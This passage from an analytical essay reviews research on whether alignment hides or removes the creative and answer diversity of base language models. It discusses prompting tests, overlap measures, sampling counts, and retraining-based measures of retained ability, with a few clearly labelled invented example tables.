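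Research on confidence gives another reason for caution. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, who found that a model's stated confidence is less reliable than the confidence researchers can recover from its token probabilities, and more often too high. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes earlier findings that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Asking for several candidate answers with probabilities sometimes makes the numbers more accurate and sometimes less. But these studies measure how well a model's confidence matches whether it is right, not how often it would tell a particular joke.

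Zhang and colleagues compared stated probabilities with RedPajama, which tests only the third kind of match. To test the first, a researcher could ask an aligned model for probabilities, then draw thousands of ordinary answers from it and compare how often each appears with its stated probability. To test the second, the researcher would count answers from the base model instead.

If a prompt gets an aligned model to list jokes it had stopped giving, the list shows that the model can still produce them, even if the probabilities beside them are inaccurate. The probabilities need to be accurate only to support the stronger claim that the prompt restores the proportions in which the base model gave its answers.

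### Whether the same answers came back

Two sets of jokes can have equal diversity scores and no joke in common. Suppose a base model's coffee jokes include bitter ones about office life, absurd ones about talking beans and some in dialect. An aligned model, prompted for a list, might produce just as many different jokes, all cheerful puns on types of coffee. If both sets received the same score from the embedding model, the share of diversity retained would be 100%, even though the bitter, absurd and dialect jokes were gone.

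An overlap test could detect this. A researcher would draw a large sample from the base model, one from the aligned model with an ordinary request, and one from the aligned model with the new prompt. After removing unacceptable answers, the researcher would group the rest by idea, so that two wordings of one joke count once. Let B, A and P be the sets of ideas in these three samples. The missing ideas are those in B but not in A, and the share of them that the prompt recovers is

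$$R = \frac{|(B \setminus A) \cap P|}{|B \setminus A|}$$

The value of R means little without two comparisons. The first is a second sample from the base model, because even the base model won't repeat all of its rarer ideas in a finite number of draws. The second is a sample from an unrelated model given the same new prompt, since any competent joke writer will hit on some of the same ideas. For example, the results might look like this:

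| Source of the second set of jokes | Missing ideas found, out of 55 | R |
|---|---|---|
| The base model, sampled again | 44 | 80% |
| The aligned model with the new prompt | 22 | 40% |
| An unrelated model with the new prompt | 11 | 20% |

In this invented case, the prompt recovers half of what sampling the base model again would find. The prompted model also scores higher than an unrelated model, which suggests that some of what it recovered was specific to its own base model. If it had only matched the unrelated model's 20%, its jokes could still have been good, but they would not have been evidence that the prompt had recovered its base model's repertoire.

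Grouping answers by idea is the weak point of the test. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* uses a program to decide whether two answers are equivalent, and the program agreed with human labels on 79% of pairs in one set and 88% in another. Across thousands of pairs, errors at that rate could create or hide a lot of overlap, so people would need to check the matches that decide the result.

A researcher with access to the weights can supplement the test without sampling, by measuring the probability the aligned model assigns to each joke the base model produced. If the new prompt restores the old range, it should raise these probabilities more than those of equally good jokes from other sources.

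Neither the Tülu experiment nor the RedPajama comparison is an overlap test, because neither compares the aligned model's answers with those of its own base model.

### Choosing among prompts

The lower bound will be too high if researchers try many prompts and report only the best result. Suppose 20 prompts have no effect, but chance makes their diversity scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 20 will be about 3.7 points above the true average. For Tülu, that would look like closing 11% of the gap. Researchers can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and measuring its effect on another.

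Zhang and colleagues compared several prompt wordings on the poem task, then used the best one for each variant in all their experiments. This selection could have made their poem results slightly too high. It can't explain most of the effect, because the prompt also worked on stories and jokes, and the gain was larger for jokes than for poems.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* gives an idea of how large the inflation can be, though it compares models rather than prompts. On one set of questions, the best single model had a diversity coverage of 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each question after seeing the scores raised this to 33.0%. A program trained to predict the best model in advance reached only 26.3%, so it captured just over a quarter of the apparent improvement. Choosing the best prompt for each poem after scoring the poems would have the same flaw.

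Combining the outputs of many prompts creates a different problem. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists several methods that vary the prompt, including personas and requests in different languages. If a model always told the same joke in English, another in Spanish and a third in Japanese, the pooled answers would look diverse. This would be evidence only of repertoire and steerability, as it is when a user requests each joke in turn.

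### When a prompt fails

An unsuccessful prompt also does not prove that the range is gone. *Forty Shades of Blue* asked Qwen3-8B to name a shade of blue 100 times and got about 18 different shades. With String Seed of Thought, a prompting method that uses random strings as a source of variation, the model gave only about 16.

Qwen3-8B may know more shades of blue than the fewer than 20 it named, because the prompt tests how well the model can use a random string to vary its choice. The results of *Failure to Mix* make this explanation plausible, since models that can't follow a simple instruction to vary an output between calls may also struggle to use a random string. After the researchers retrained Qwen3-8B to give varied answers, it named 40 shades, though it may have learned some of them during retraining.

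A model that seems limited can do much better when the request changes. When *No Single Best Model for Diversity* asked models for all the answers at once, nearly every model eventually covered more than 90% of the correct answers to simple questions with a fixed answer set. Someone who had tested only separate requests would have greatly underestimated what the models knew.

How much a failed prompt counts as evidence depends on what else the researcher has tried. If 5% of all reasonable prompts would restore the missing variety, 20 prompts chosen at random would all fail 36% of the time, whereas 100 would all fail only 0.6% of the time. But researchers don't choose prompts at random. They tend to try variations on ideas they have already had, so 100 similar failures may be little more informative than one. A failure also counts for more if the base model is known to have had the answers.

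## Whether the range was there before alignment

Every figure for recovered diversity depends on the base model's score, including the 66.8% that Zhang and colleagues report for Tülu. Their base model scored 45.4% for diversity on poems, and the aligned model reached 30.3% with Verbalized Sampling. However, bad poems can raise a diversity score as well as good ones. The aligned model would still lack a third of the base model's diversity if all of it came from good poems, but it would already match everything worth recovering if bad poems accounted for about 15 of the 45.4 points.

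### Random numbers, games and poems

The best case that base models have real range comes from tasks that require unpredictability. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four aligned versions: Meta's own, and Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe. They tested each at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

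They first asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. The aligned models strongly preferred 7, and Meta's version answered 7 most of the time. The base models' answers were much more evenly spread, though 7 was still the most common. Post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference, unlike in Janus's test, where the favourite number changed.

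When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, every model's answers became more even overall, and those of the three 70B Tülu models were more even than their base's. But the aligned models did this by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base models most often produced three repeats, while all the aligned models most often produced none. Asking for a list can therefore restore an even spread without making the answers random, much as *Failure to Mix* found with lists of ones and zeros.

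The models also played two games against a program that had access to the probability of each move they might make next and chose the best reply. In hide and seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places and the program searched one. Each 70B model's score is the percentage of rounds it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
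| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's aligned model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in both games but still fell well short of random play. Its choices were less lopsided, but this is little evidence about the range of what it could produce, because playing both games perfectly takes only a few lines of code and no knowledge.

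Poems are a better test of repertoire. West and Potts asked the 70B models for four-line poems on everyday topics and kept only outputs of the right length, which probably removed some of the base model's worst attempts. People then compared pairs of poems by the base model, Meta's aligned model and the full Tülu, using five poems per model on each of four topics. In separate tasks, they judged which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred.

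The base model wrote the most original poem on each of the four topics. If the three models were equally likely to win, this would happen about 1% of the time. Its best coffee poem is about adenosine and synapses, while one of Tülu's begins "Rich aroma fills the air". But the base model never won on pleasantness, and it won on preference for only one topic. Its poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15.

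The judges therefore recognised originality in poems they didn't much like. Across all the poems, preference correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If the people who supply preference data have similar tastes, training on their choices would favour pleasant poems over original ones. The contest was small, though, and it rewarded each model's best poem, which helps a model whose output varies a lot in quality. A poem can also seem original just because it is odd.

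Essays that people wrote with a model's help are another sign that the range was real. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which Padmakumar and He found that essays written with an RLHF-trained model were less diverse than essays written with a base model. People don't usually leave nonsense in their essays, so noise probably doesn't explain the difference.

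### Nine different answers to a factual question

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) found a much larger contrast between base and aligned models on factual questions. Liu gave 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to the base and aligned versions of Qwen3-14B, and had each model answer every question ten times. Liu then clustered the answers by wording, joining two answers if the letter pairs they shared made up at least 40% of all the letter pairs in either.

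The base model's ten answers to each question formed 9.26 clusters on average, and the aligned model's formed 3.58. The aligned model's answers all fell into one cluster for 28.5% of questions, compared with 1% for the base model. Liu concludes that the base model's answers reflect genuine diversity in its knowledge and that alignment suppresses this diversity.

That conclusion is doubtful because most factual questions have only one or a few right answers. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the aligned model answered ten times that they pass harmlessly through the body, as a well-informed person would. If a model gives nine different answers to such a question, either most of them are wrong or they are different wordings of the same answer, and neither kind of range is worth recovering. Some questions have more than one defensible answer. When asked what Paul Revere said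 on his midnight ride, the aligned model gave both the popular misquotation and the historical version. But even there, its answers formed only two to four clusters.

Liu reports that the base model's answers were meaningful and not random text, but bases this on reading samples, not on counting correct answers. A researcher would have to count the distinct correct answers each model gave to tell knowledge from error.

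Wording explains part of the contrast. Liu limited answers to 40 tokens, and short answers to the same question tend to look alike. In a follow-up with 50 questions, the aligned model's average rose from 3.02 clusters at 40 tokens to 8.30 at 200 tokens, close to the base model's original figure, because the same model had more room to vary its phrasing. In a larger test of 790 questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster for 40% of questions when grouped by wording and 79% when grouped by meaning.

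Answer length doesn't fully explain the gap between base and aligned models, because Liu also reports that with 200-token answers to 200 questions, the aligned model still produced a single cluster for 33.5% of questions and the base model for none. But the gap varies widely between models. The aligned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B averaged 7.87 and 7.27 clusters. The average for the 8B version of Tülu 3 barely changed, from 9.46 in its base model to 9.31 after the full training recipe. Yet the 70B version lost three quarters of its diversity on poems after DPO. Model size may account for some of that difference, but clusters of factual answers seem to be a poor guide to creative range.

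### Variety gathered into longer answers

Some of the variety across a base model's answers may survive alignment as variety within each answer. If five people ask whether a controversial claim is true, a base model might say yes to three of them and no to two, while an aligned model gives all five a similar answer that includes the arguments on both sides.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the apparent loss of diversity comes from removing poor content and combining information from several answers into one. Distributional pluralism spreads different views over separate answers, while Overton pluralism puts them in a single answer. The researchers compared the 7B versions of Llama 2 and its aligned counterpart, Llama 2 Chat, on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, mostly from online forums.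 Each model answered each question five times. The similarity between two answers is the number of word stems they share divided by the number that appear in either.

| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial questions: similarity between answers | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Controversial questions: average length in words | 37 | 412 |
| Controversial questions: helpfulness out of 5 | 2.21 | 4.78 |
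| Open-ended questions: similarity between answers | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Open-ended questions: average length in words | 149 | 552 |
| Open-ended questions: helpfulness out of 5 | 3.08 | 4.94 |

Lake and colleagues looked for what the aligned model left out by having GPT-4 rate how much of each base answer an aligned answer covered, and how helpful the base answer was. On the open-ended questions, base answers with a lot of content missing from the aligned answer were mostly unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what the aligned answer contained. On the controversial questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, whereas the aligned model gave both sides much more often.

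This is good evidence that an aligned model can lose diversity between answers without losing much useful information. But it applies to questions whose answers can be combined. An advice column can list six ways to manage your time, but a four-line poem can't combine a bitter version with a cheerful one, and a story can have only so many plots. Lake and colleagues tested only question answering, and they used small models. They also set the temperature to 0.5, which would have made the base model's answers less varied than usual.

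The result may also help explain why list prompts work. If post-training teaches a model to gather several possibilities into one answer, a request for five jokes matches that training, unlike a request for one.

### Diversity among good outputs

Researchers can deal with noise more directly by counting only outputs that meet a standard of quality. Shypula and colleagues call the result effective semantic diversity. Their main test used 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which described the input to a program but not what the program should do with it. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical results on all the inputs, however differently they were written. In its simplest form, the measure is

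$$\text{effective diversity} = \frac{\text{number of distinct valid programs}}{\text{number of programs written}}$$

Preference-trained models often scored lower than base or SFT-only models on diversity measures that ignored quality. They scored higher on effective diversity because they produced many more valid programs, which outweighed the greater repetition among those programs.

The following invented figures show how all of this can be true at once.

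| | Base model | Preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 100 | 100 |
| Valid programs | 20 | 80 |
| Distinct valid programs | 18 | 40 |
| Effective diversity | 18% | 40% |
| Share of valid programs that are distinct | 90% | 50% |

A programmer looking for ideas would do better with the preference-trained model, which supplies 40 usable ones instead of 18. But the base model's 18 could include several that the other model never writes. The last row overstates the base model's advantage, because a larger set of programs naturally includes more repeats. Shypula and colleagues therefore measured diversity among valid programs by comparing them in pairs, and the preference-trained models were still less diverse. Karouzos and colleagues also found that Olmo 3's correct answers became less varied.

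For stories, Shypula and colleagues used 100 creative-writing prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini score each story's quality and each pair's similarity from 0 to 1. They calculated a pair's score by multiplying the two stories' quality scores by one minus their similarity. For example, two base-model stories with a quality of 0.4 each and a similarity of 0.2 would score 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.13. Two stories with a quality of 0.8 each and a similarity of 0.6 would score 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.26. The second pair scores twice as high even though its stories differ half as much, because the formula multiplies the quality of both stories.

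Preference-trained models did better on this measure too, which shows that a raw diversity score makes base models look more useful than they are. The preference-trained models may still have lost stories the base model could write, since higher quality can hide a large loss of variety.

### Rivers, sandwiches and "Sure! Happy to help"

Some of an aligned model's narrowness may also come from its base model. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) prints one answer to "Write a metaphor involving time" from each of twelve models. These are two sizes of Tülu 3 and two of Olmo 3, each after SFT, after preference training and after the full recipe. All twelve compare time to a river. Tülu 3 is built on Llama 3.1, while Olmo 3 has its own base model, so the comparison didn't come from a shared base model.

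Across 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity between a model's answers was already between 0.71 and 0.81 after SFT, and between 0.81 and 0.84 at the end of training. Mostly the same requests produced the most uniform answers at both points. SFT might have created this uniformity or exposed a preference that the base model already had.

To test whether the range was there before alignment, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B Llama 3.1 base model on 950 examples from LIMA, none of which involved writing metaphors, and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". The metaphors taught the model the format but avoided the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and any images that might influence the results. They then sampled 100 metaphors on each topic.

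The model still used some images more than others, most often comparing time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph, doubt to a shadow, language to a map and hope to a compass. On average, the most common image appeared in 39% of the metaphors on its topic. Changing the format to "Like a Y, X is" produced a similar but weaker pattern.

Next, the researchers tried to change these preferences by adding one metaphor per topic to the training data. They used the same request in training and testing, which should have made the new metaphor as easy as possible to reproduce. The effect depended on how common the image had been before:

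- When they added the model's favourite image, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the metaphors, depending on the topic.
- When they added its sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%.
- When they added images of food, the model didn't adopt them. It had trained on "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", but it went on comparing time to a river in 48% of its metaphors.

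Repeating the experiment with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights instead of a small added set, gave the same result. None of the food images appeared in any sample.

Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong, given another of their experiments. The model learned the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained around five to seven copies of it, less than 1% of roughly 1,000 examples. A commercial developer's training data could easily include a stock phrase many more times than that. Still, the experiments show that a model needs much less training to learn a familiar image than an unfamiliar one, which is good evidence that the base model's tendencies influence what post-training produces.

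The researchers then tested base models without changing their weights. They had Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B continue the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The metaphors varied, with images including a rubber band and a worm. On nostalgia, Llama's continuations included "a form of schizophrenia" and the smell of vanilla in a grandmother's kitchen. But when the same text began with "Sure! Happy to help.", the metaphors became much more alike. The table gives each model's most common image after that opening and the share of its metaphors that used it.

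| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B base | Olmo 3 7B base | Qwen3 8B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

A friendly opening was therefore enough to make base models converge, at least on time. The effect was weaker on the other topics, and 21% for a bridge is too low to call collapse. The base models' favourites also don't always match those of aligned models. Olmo's base model compared time to a thief, but all six post-trained Olmo models in the earlier example compared it to a river. Llama's base model most often compared nostalgia to a time machine and language to a bridge, but after the researchers' own fine-tuning the favourites were a photograph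 and a map. Base models seem to contain several sets of preferences, and post-training or a prompt can bring out different ones.

Results from changing the examples in the prompt support this interpretation. When three well-known metaphors came before the one about time, 99% of the base model's metaphors for time used a river or a thief. When the three examples were less conventional, that figure fell to 29%, and the rest used 26 other images. The same base model weights can therefore produce narrow or varied output, depending on what kind of text the model appears to be continuing.

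Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, found a similar effect by examining probabilities instead of images. They calculated each model's branching factor, the effective number of plausible ways to continue at each step. From the start of an answer, aligned models had much lower branching factors than base models. Starting a base model's answer with a word typical of assistants, such as "Sure", also lowered its branching factor. They suggest that alignment steers a model toward predictable text that the base model could already produce.

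These findings make it harder to calculate how much diversity a prompt recovers, because the result can depend on how the base model was prompted. Tülu's base model scored 45.4% on poems under one prompt, but it might have scored much less if its text had begun like an assistant's answer. If it had scored 25%, for example, the loss after DPO would be 14.2 points instead of 34.6. Verbalized Sampling's gain of 19.5 points would then exceed the whole loss, and the recovery would look complete instead of partial.

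This evidence doesn't show that post-training is harmless. If base models are varied by default and narrow when they imitate an assistant, training a model to always behave like an assistant still narrows its default. This fits the persona account and leaves open the possibility that other, more varied characters remain in the model.

The evidence on metaphors has other limits, most of which Fortier and colleagues acknowledge. They tested five topics and fine-tuned only one base model, using far less data than developers do. They didn't examine the base models' training text, so they can't say where the preferences came from. Recent base models have probably also read many conversations with chatbots. If so, "Sure! Happy to help." may have prompted them to imitate earlier aligned models, and alignment could have caused some of the base models' narrowness. The researchers mention a similar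 explanation for Qwen3, which needed less guidance to converge.

### People as the yardstick

A base model's range isn't necessarily a high standard. Murthy and colleagues also compared their simulated populations with real people. In one of their tests, people had chosen a colour for each of 199 words, twice. Each person's two choices for a word were more alike than the choices of two different people, which means that people disagreed with each other rather than sharing the same loose associations. This comparison helps separate real variety from noise, because a model that picks colours at random would be inconsistent without representing different points of view.

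The human score for this kind of disagreement was 15.82, and no model reached it. In the second test, people and models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Their answers gave an estimate of the probability that a population held more than one concept of each. For people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored far lower, and they generally didn't show more disagreement about politicians than about animals. A few models without preference training reached the human level, although the paper's abstract says no model has human-like diversity.

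In both tests, preference training was associated with less diversity. But nearly all the comparison models had already been through instruction training. The only model without any post-training, the base Llama 2 7B, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of the results. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how varied the models were before post-training.

Other comparisons with people have the same gap. Fortier and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025) and Kendro and colleagues (2026), who found that models' language is less rich than people's and that newer models write less like people than older ones do. Kendro and colleagues studied four ChatGPT models, all aligned. A decline between versions could come from changes in post-training, the original training data or both.

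*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 100 requests that Fortier and colleagues used, reported that when a question has many good answers, a model tends to repeat similar ones, and different models give similar answers to each other. If each developer's post-training narrowed its model in an unrelated way, we would expect different models to settle on different answers. The similarity suggests a common cause, such as the large overlap in the text that base models learn from. But developers also use similar post-training methods and sometimes train on the output of each other's models, so similarity between aligned models doesn't prove that their base models already gave similar answers.

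Settling this requires giving people, a base model and an aligned model the same task and counting only acceptable answers. Suppose people scored 60 on the poem task, the base model 45 and the aligned model 11. The aligned model would be 49 points below people, but alignment could have hidden or removed at most 34 of those points, because the base model was already 15 below. A better prompt might still recover some of the missing 15, since base models also produce more variety under some prompts than others, but that variety would not have been hidden by alignment.

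## Tests that go beyond prompting

Even with good prompts, aligned models produce less varied writing than their base models. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters for stories beginning "Once upon a time". They had another model label each story's genre, location, main character and five other features, then measured how widely the labels varied. Asking an aligned model for several stories at once raised the variety, but not to the base model's level. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger aligned models mostly wrote less varied ones.

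Some of the missing variety was probably in poor stories, which base models often write. The model may still be able to produce the rest, even though the prompts the researchers tried didn't elicit it, or it may have lost that ability. Researchers can investigate in four other ways: drawing very many samples, retraining the model briefly, restoring some of the base model's weights, and reading the model's internal activity.

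### Drawing many samples

If a model gives a response with probability p, the chance of not getting it in one try is 1 − p. Separate tries are independent, so the chance of missing it k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Setting P to one half gives k = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p), which is about 0.69/p when p is small. In the earlier example of typicality bias, strong sharpening reduced the rarest joke's probability from 10% to 0.008%. The model would need about 8,700 samples for an even chance of telling that joke at least once.

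| Probability of the joke | Samples for an even chance | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 0.8% | 87 | 373 |
| 0.008% | about 8,700 | about 37,400 |

A researcher who stopped at 100 samples would miss the 0.008% joke more than 99% of the time.

A researcher who already has the text of the missing joke can calculate p, the probability that a single sample produces it, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to the joke's tokens. A 12-token joke whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a p of one in 4,096, so the researcher would need about 2,800 samples for an even chance of seeing it. This overestimates the number needed, because the model might tell the same joke in other words.

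If an aligned model, sampled enough times, produces the missing responses much more often than a model that never learned them, its creative range is probably suppressed. If it produces them no more often, the range is absent for practical purposes.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to problems whose answers a program can check. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. They mainly compared base models with versions trained on mathematics by RLVR, with no supervised fine-tuning in between.

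The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on all the math benchmarks with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

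The base models could therefore already solve many problems that they usually got wrong, and training mostly made those solutions more common. But training also made some other solutions so rare that they didn't appear in 256 attempts. By that measure, the trained models had lost those abilities, though millions of attempts might have found them.

A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong argument, and more attempts make this more likely. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved at least once in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The base model had at least one correct argument for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25, so the base model's success was not mainly due to luck.

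The researchers then tested whether the trained model did worse only because it put too much probability on its most likely solutions. They raised its temperature until its output was as spread out as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still did worse than the base model. If training had sharpened the probabilities equally at every choice, the change should have restored the base model's performance. Training had probably also changed which solutions were likely, or sharpened some choices much more than others, and a single temperature setting can't reverse either effect.

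Adding a KL penalty didn't help either. With β at 0.001, single attempts succeeded about as often as without the penalty, but the success rate over 128 attempts was much lower. This is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point. It suggests that the formula for reward training is not a reliable way to predict which of the model's original abilities survive training.

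*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the general conclusion, claiming that reinforcement learning can extend reasoning beyond the base model if training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods in use at the time, so a better method could add abilities without contradicting their results. Training can also add some solutions while losing others, so evidence of new abilities wouldn't show that the old ones had survived.

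Sampling settings can make a response impossible to find. In the earlier example, "file" has a probability of 0.90 as the next token after "Why did the coffee". At a temperature of 0.6, this rises to 0.98. A top-p of 0.95 then keeps only "file", so jokes that continue with "break" or "cross" can't appear, however many samples are drawn. Yue and colleagues used these settings for both kinds of model. Since top-p removes more tokens from a sharper distribution, their results may exaggerate how much the trained models lost.

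Removing such limits lets in bad responses along with rare good ones. *Sampling More, Getting Less* examined this problem in 14 models. The researchers had each model continue a text from different possible next tokens, and another model judged whether each result made sense. Good and bad tokens were mixed far down the models' rankings of possible next tokens. In one story-writing test with a Qwen model, the researchers gradually extended the cut-off to the 80,000th token. The share of allowed tokens that were good fell sharply near the start, while the share of all good tokens that were allowed rose only slowly.

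These errors build up over a text. If a cut-off keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of ten points where a story could branch, only 11% of the good stories can appear.

To see what better selection could achieve, the researchers restricted the first two steps to tokens the judge had approved, then let the model continue normally. Embedding diversity reached 0.40, versus 0.33 with the best ordinary cut-off and 0.25 with no cut-off. The difference is modest compared with the spread of about 0.15 around each average. The experiment suggests that the models had more good continuations available than they usually produced, but the judge had to pick them out, so the result is partly due to the selector, as it was with the program UNIFORM.

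US states gave a clearer result. The researchers gave the sampling software the number of correct tokens at each step, but not which ones they were, and it kept that many of the top-ranked tokens. With a suitable temperature, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could then name all the states about equally often and give no wrong answers. The aligned model had ranked every correct continuation above the incorrect ones, but had given the correct ones very uneven probabilities. This is good evidence of suppression if the base model named states more evenly, but the study doesn't show which stage of training caused the imbalance, and states are an easier case than stories.

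### Retraining the model briefly

If an aligned model has kept a capability, a few training examples may be enough to make the model show it often again, whereas a model that has lost the capability has to learn it from the examples. Similarly, someone who spoke French as a child usually relearns it faster than a beginner learns it. Quick relearning is therefore a sign of suppression if a model that never had the capability learns more slowly. If both models need equally many examples, the aligned model probably lacked the capability.

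Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much useful information a model absorbs during retraining. Just before training on each example, the researcher records the model's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct answer. The researcher then subtracts the finished model's average loss on new examples. The total over n training examples is the excess description length, or EDL:

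$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the losses use base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 5 bits per example and end at 1 bit after 100 examples. The first falls to 1 bit after a single example, so its EDL is 4 bits. The second improves steadily, so its EDL is about 200 bits. Testing them only before and after training would give identical results, even though the first model needed little more than a hint and the second had to learn much more from the examples.

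To test creative range, the examples could be a varied set of coffee jokes. A model that gives nearly all its probability to the mugging joke would have a high loss on the others. If training on a few examples lowered its loss on many jokes it had not seen in training, it probably already had much of the ability to tell them.

Donoway and colleagues explain how one example can have such a large effect. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example can show which kind of answer the task requires, and a model that can already add has nothing more to learn. Teaching an ability with many parts takes more examples, because they have to cover every part. If each example illustrates one of 50 equally common themes at random, covering them all takes about 225 examples on average.

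A fast early drop in loss can still be misleading, because many tasks require both a format and an ability, and models usually learn the format first. A model that learns to give a one-line joke instead of a paragraph may quickly reduce its loss without learning any new jokes. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the part of the output that contains the answer. EDL also depends on the training method, so researchers should train the models they compare in the same way. The paper's proofs and simplified examples explain why fast relearning suggests retention, but they don't provide a threshold in bits that separates retained abilities from newly learned ones.

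The amount of data needed in practice can be large. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four aligned models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question matched, then divided the model's match rate by the human rate. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model effectively chooses from half as many answers as people do.

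Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey. The smallest training sets barely changed these ratios. The fourth model's ratio started closest to 1, but the model became less varied at first, and its ratio reached 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10% of the human level on every survey.

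The smallest sets weren't enough to make the models answer as variedly as people. This is evidence, though weak, that a small push can't restore their range. The survey prompts listed the possible answers, so they tested how evenly the models spread their choices, not whether the models could come up with answers themselves. The models also had to match particular groups of people, whose opinions they may never have learned well. The experiment included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training caused the original mismatch.

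A theorem in the same paper shows why eventual success proves so little. If C is the probability that two independent answers match, p is the distribution of people's answers and q is the model's distribution, then

$$\left|C(p) - C(q)\right| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

As the model's distribution approaches the human one, the right-hand side approaches zero, so the model's diversity must approach the human level, whatever the model could do before training. Only the speed of the recovery and how far it extends beyond the training data can indicate what the model had kept.

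Fine-tuning on narrow data instead reduces the variety of a model's output. Springer and colleagues found that models became less varied as the number of instruction-training examples increased. They propose that the examples cover a smaller range of subjects than the base model's training text, and that the model learns this narrowness along with how to follow instructions. Skobelev and colleagues tested four models on writing computer programs. Two started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and fine-tuning on human solutions brought all four closer to the human level.

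Springer and colleagues also trained models to write a short description of a text's subject before the text itself. During post-training, they prevented the examples from directly changing how the models chose these descriptions. On the story task, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way lost roughly 85% less diversity than one with ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that much of the usual loss comes from a narrower choice of subjects and can be avoided. It doesn't show that ordinary aligned models still have the wider range of subjects, because the models in this experiment were trained differently from the start.

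Other kinds of retraining clearly teach a model new abilities. Yue and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's written solutions, a process called distillation. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they compared, so they concluded that it had learned new ways of reasoning. A researcher who had tested only the aligned model and its distilled version could have mistaken the same improvement for the return of a hidden ability.

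*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) is harder to classify. It reports blind comparisons between text by expert human writers and text by AI. The judges included 28 readers trained in creative writing, who favoured the human writers when the AI was only prompted. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors, these readers favoured the AI, with odds ratios of 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 1.87 for quality, where 1 means no preference. General readers with a college education favoured the fine-tuned AI even more strongly.

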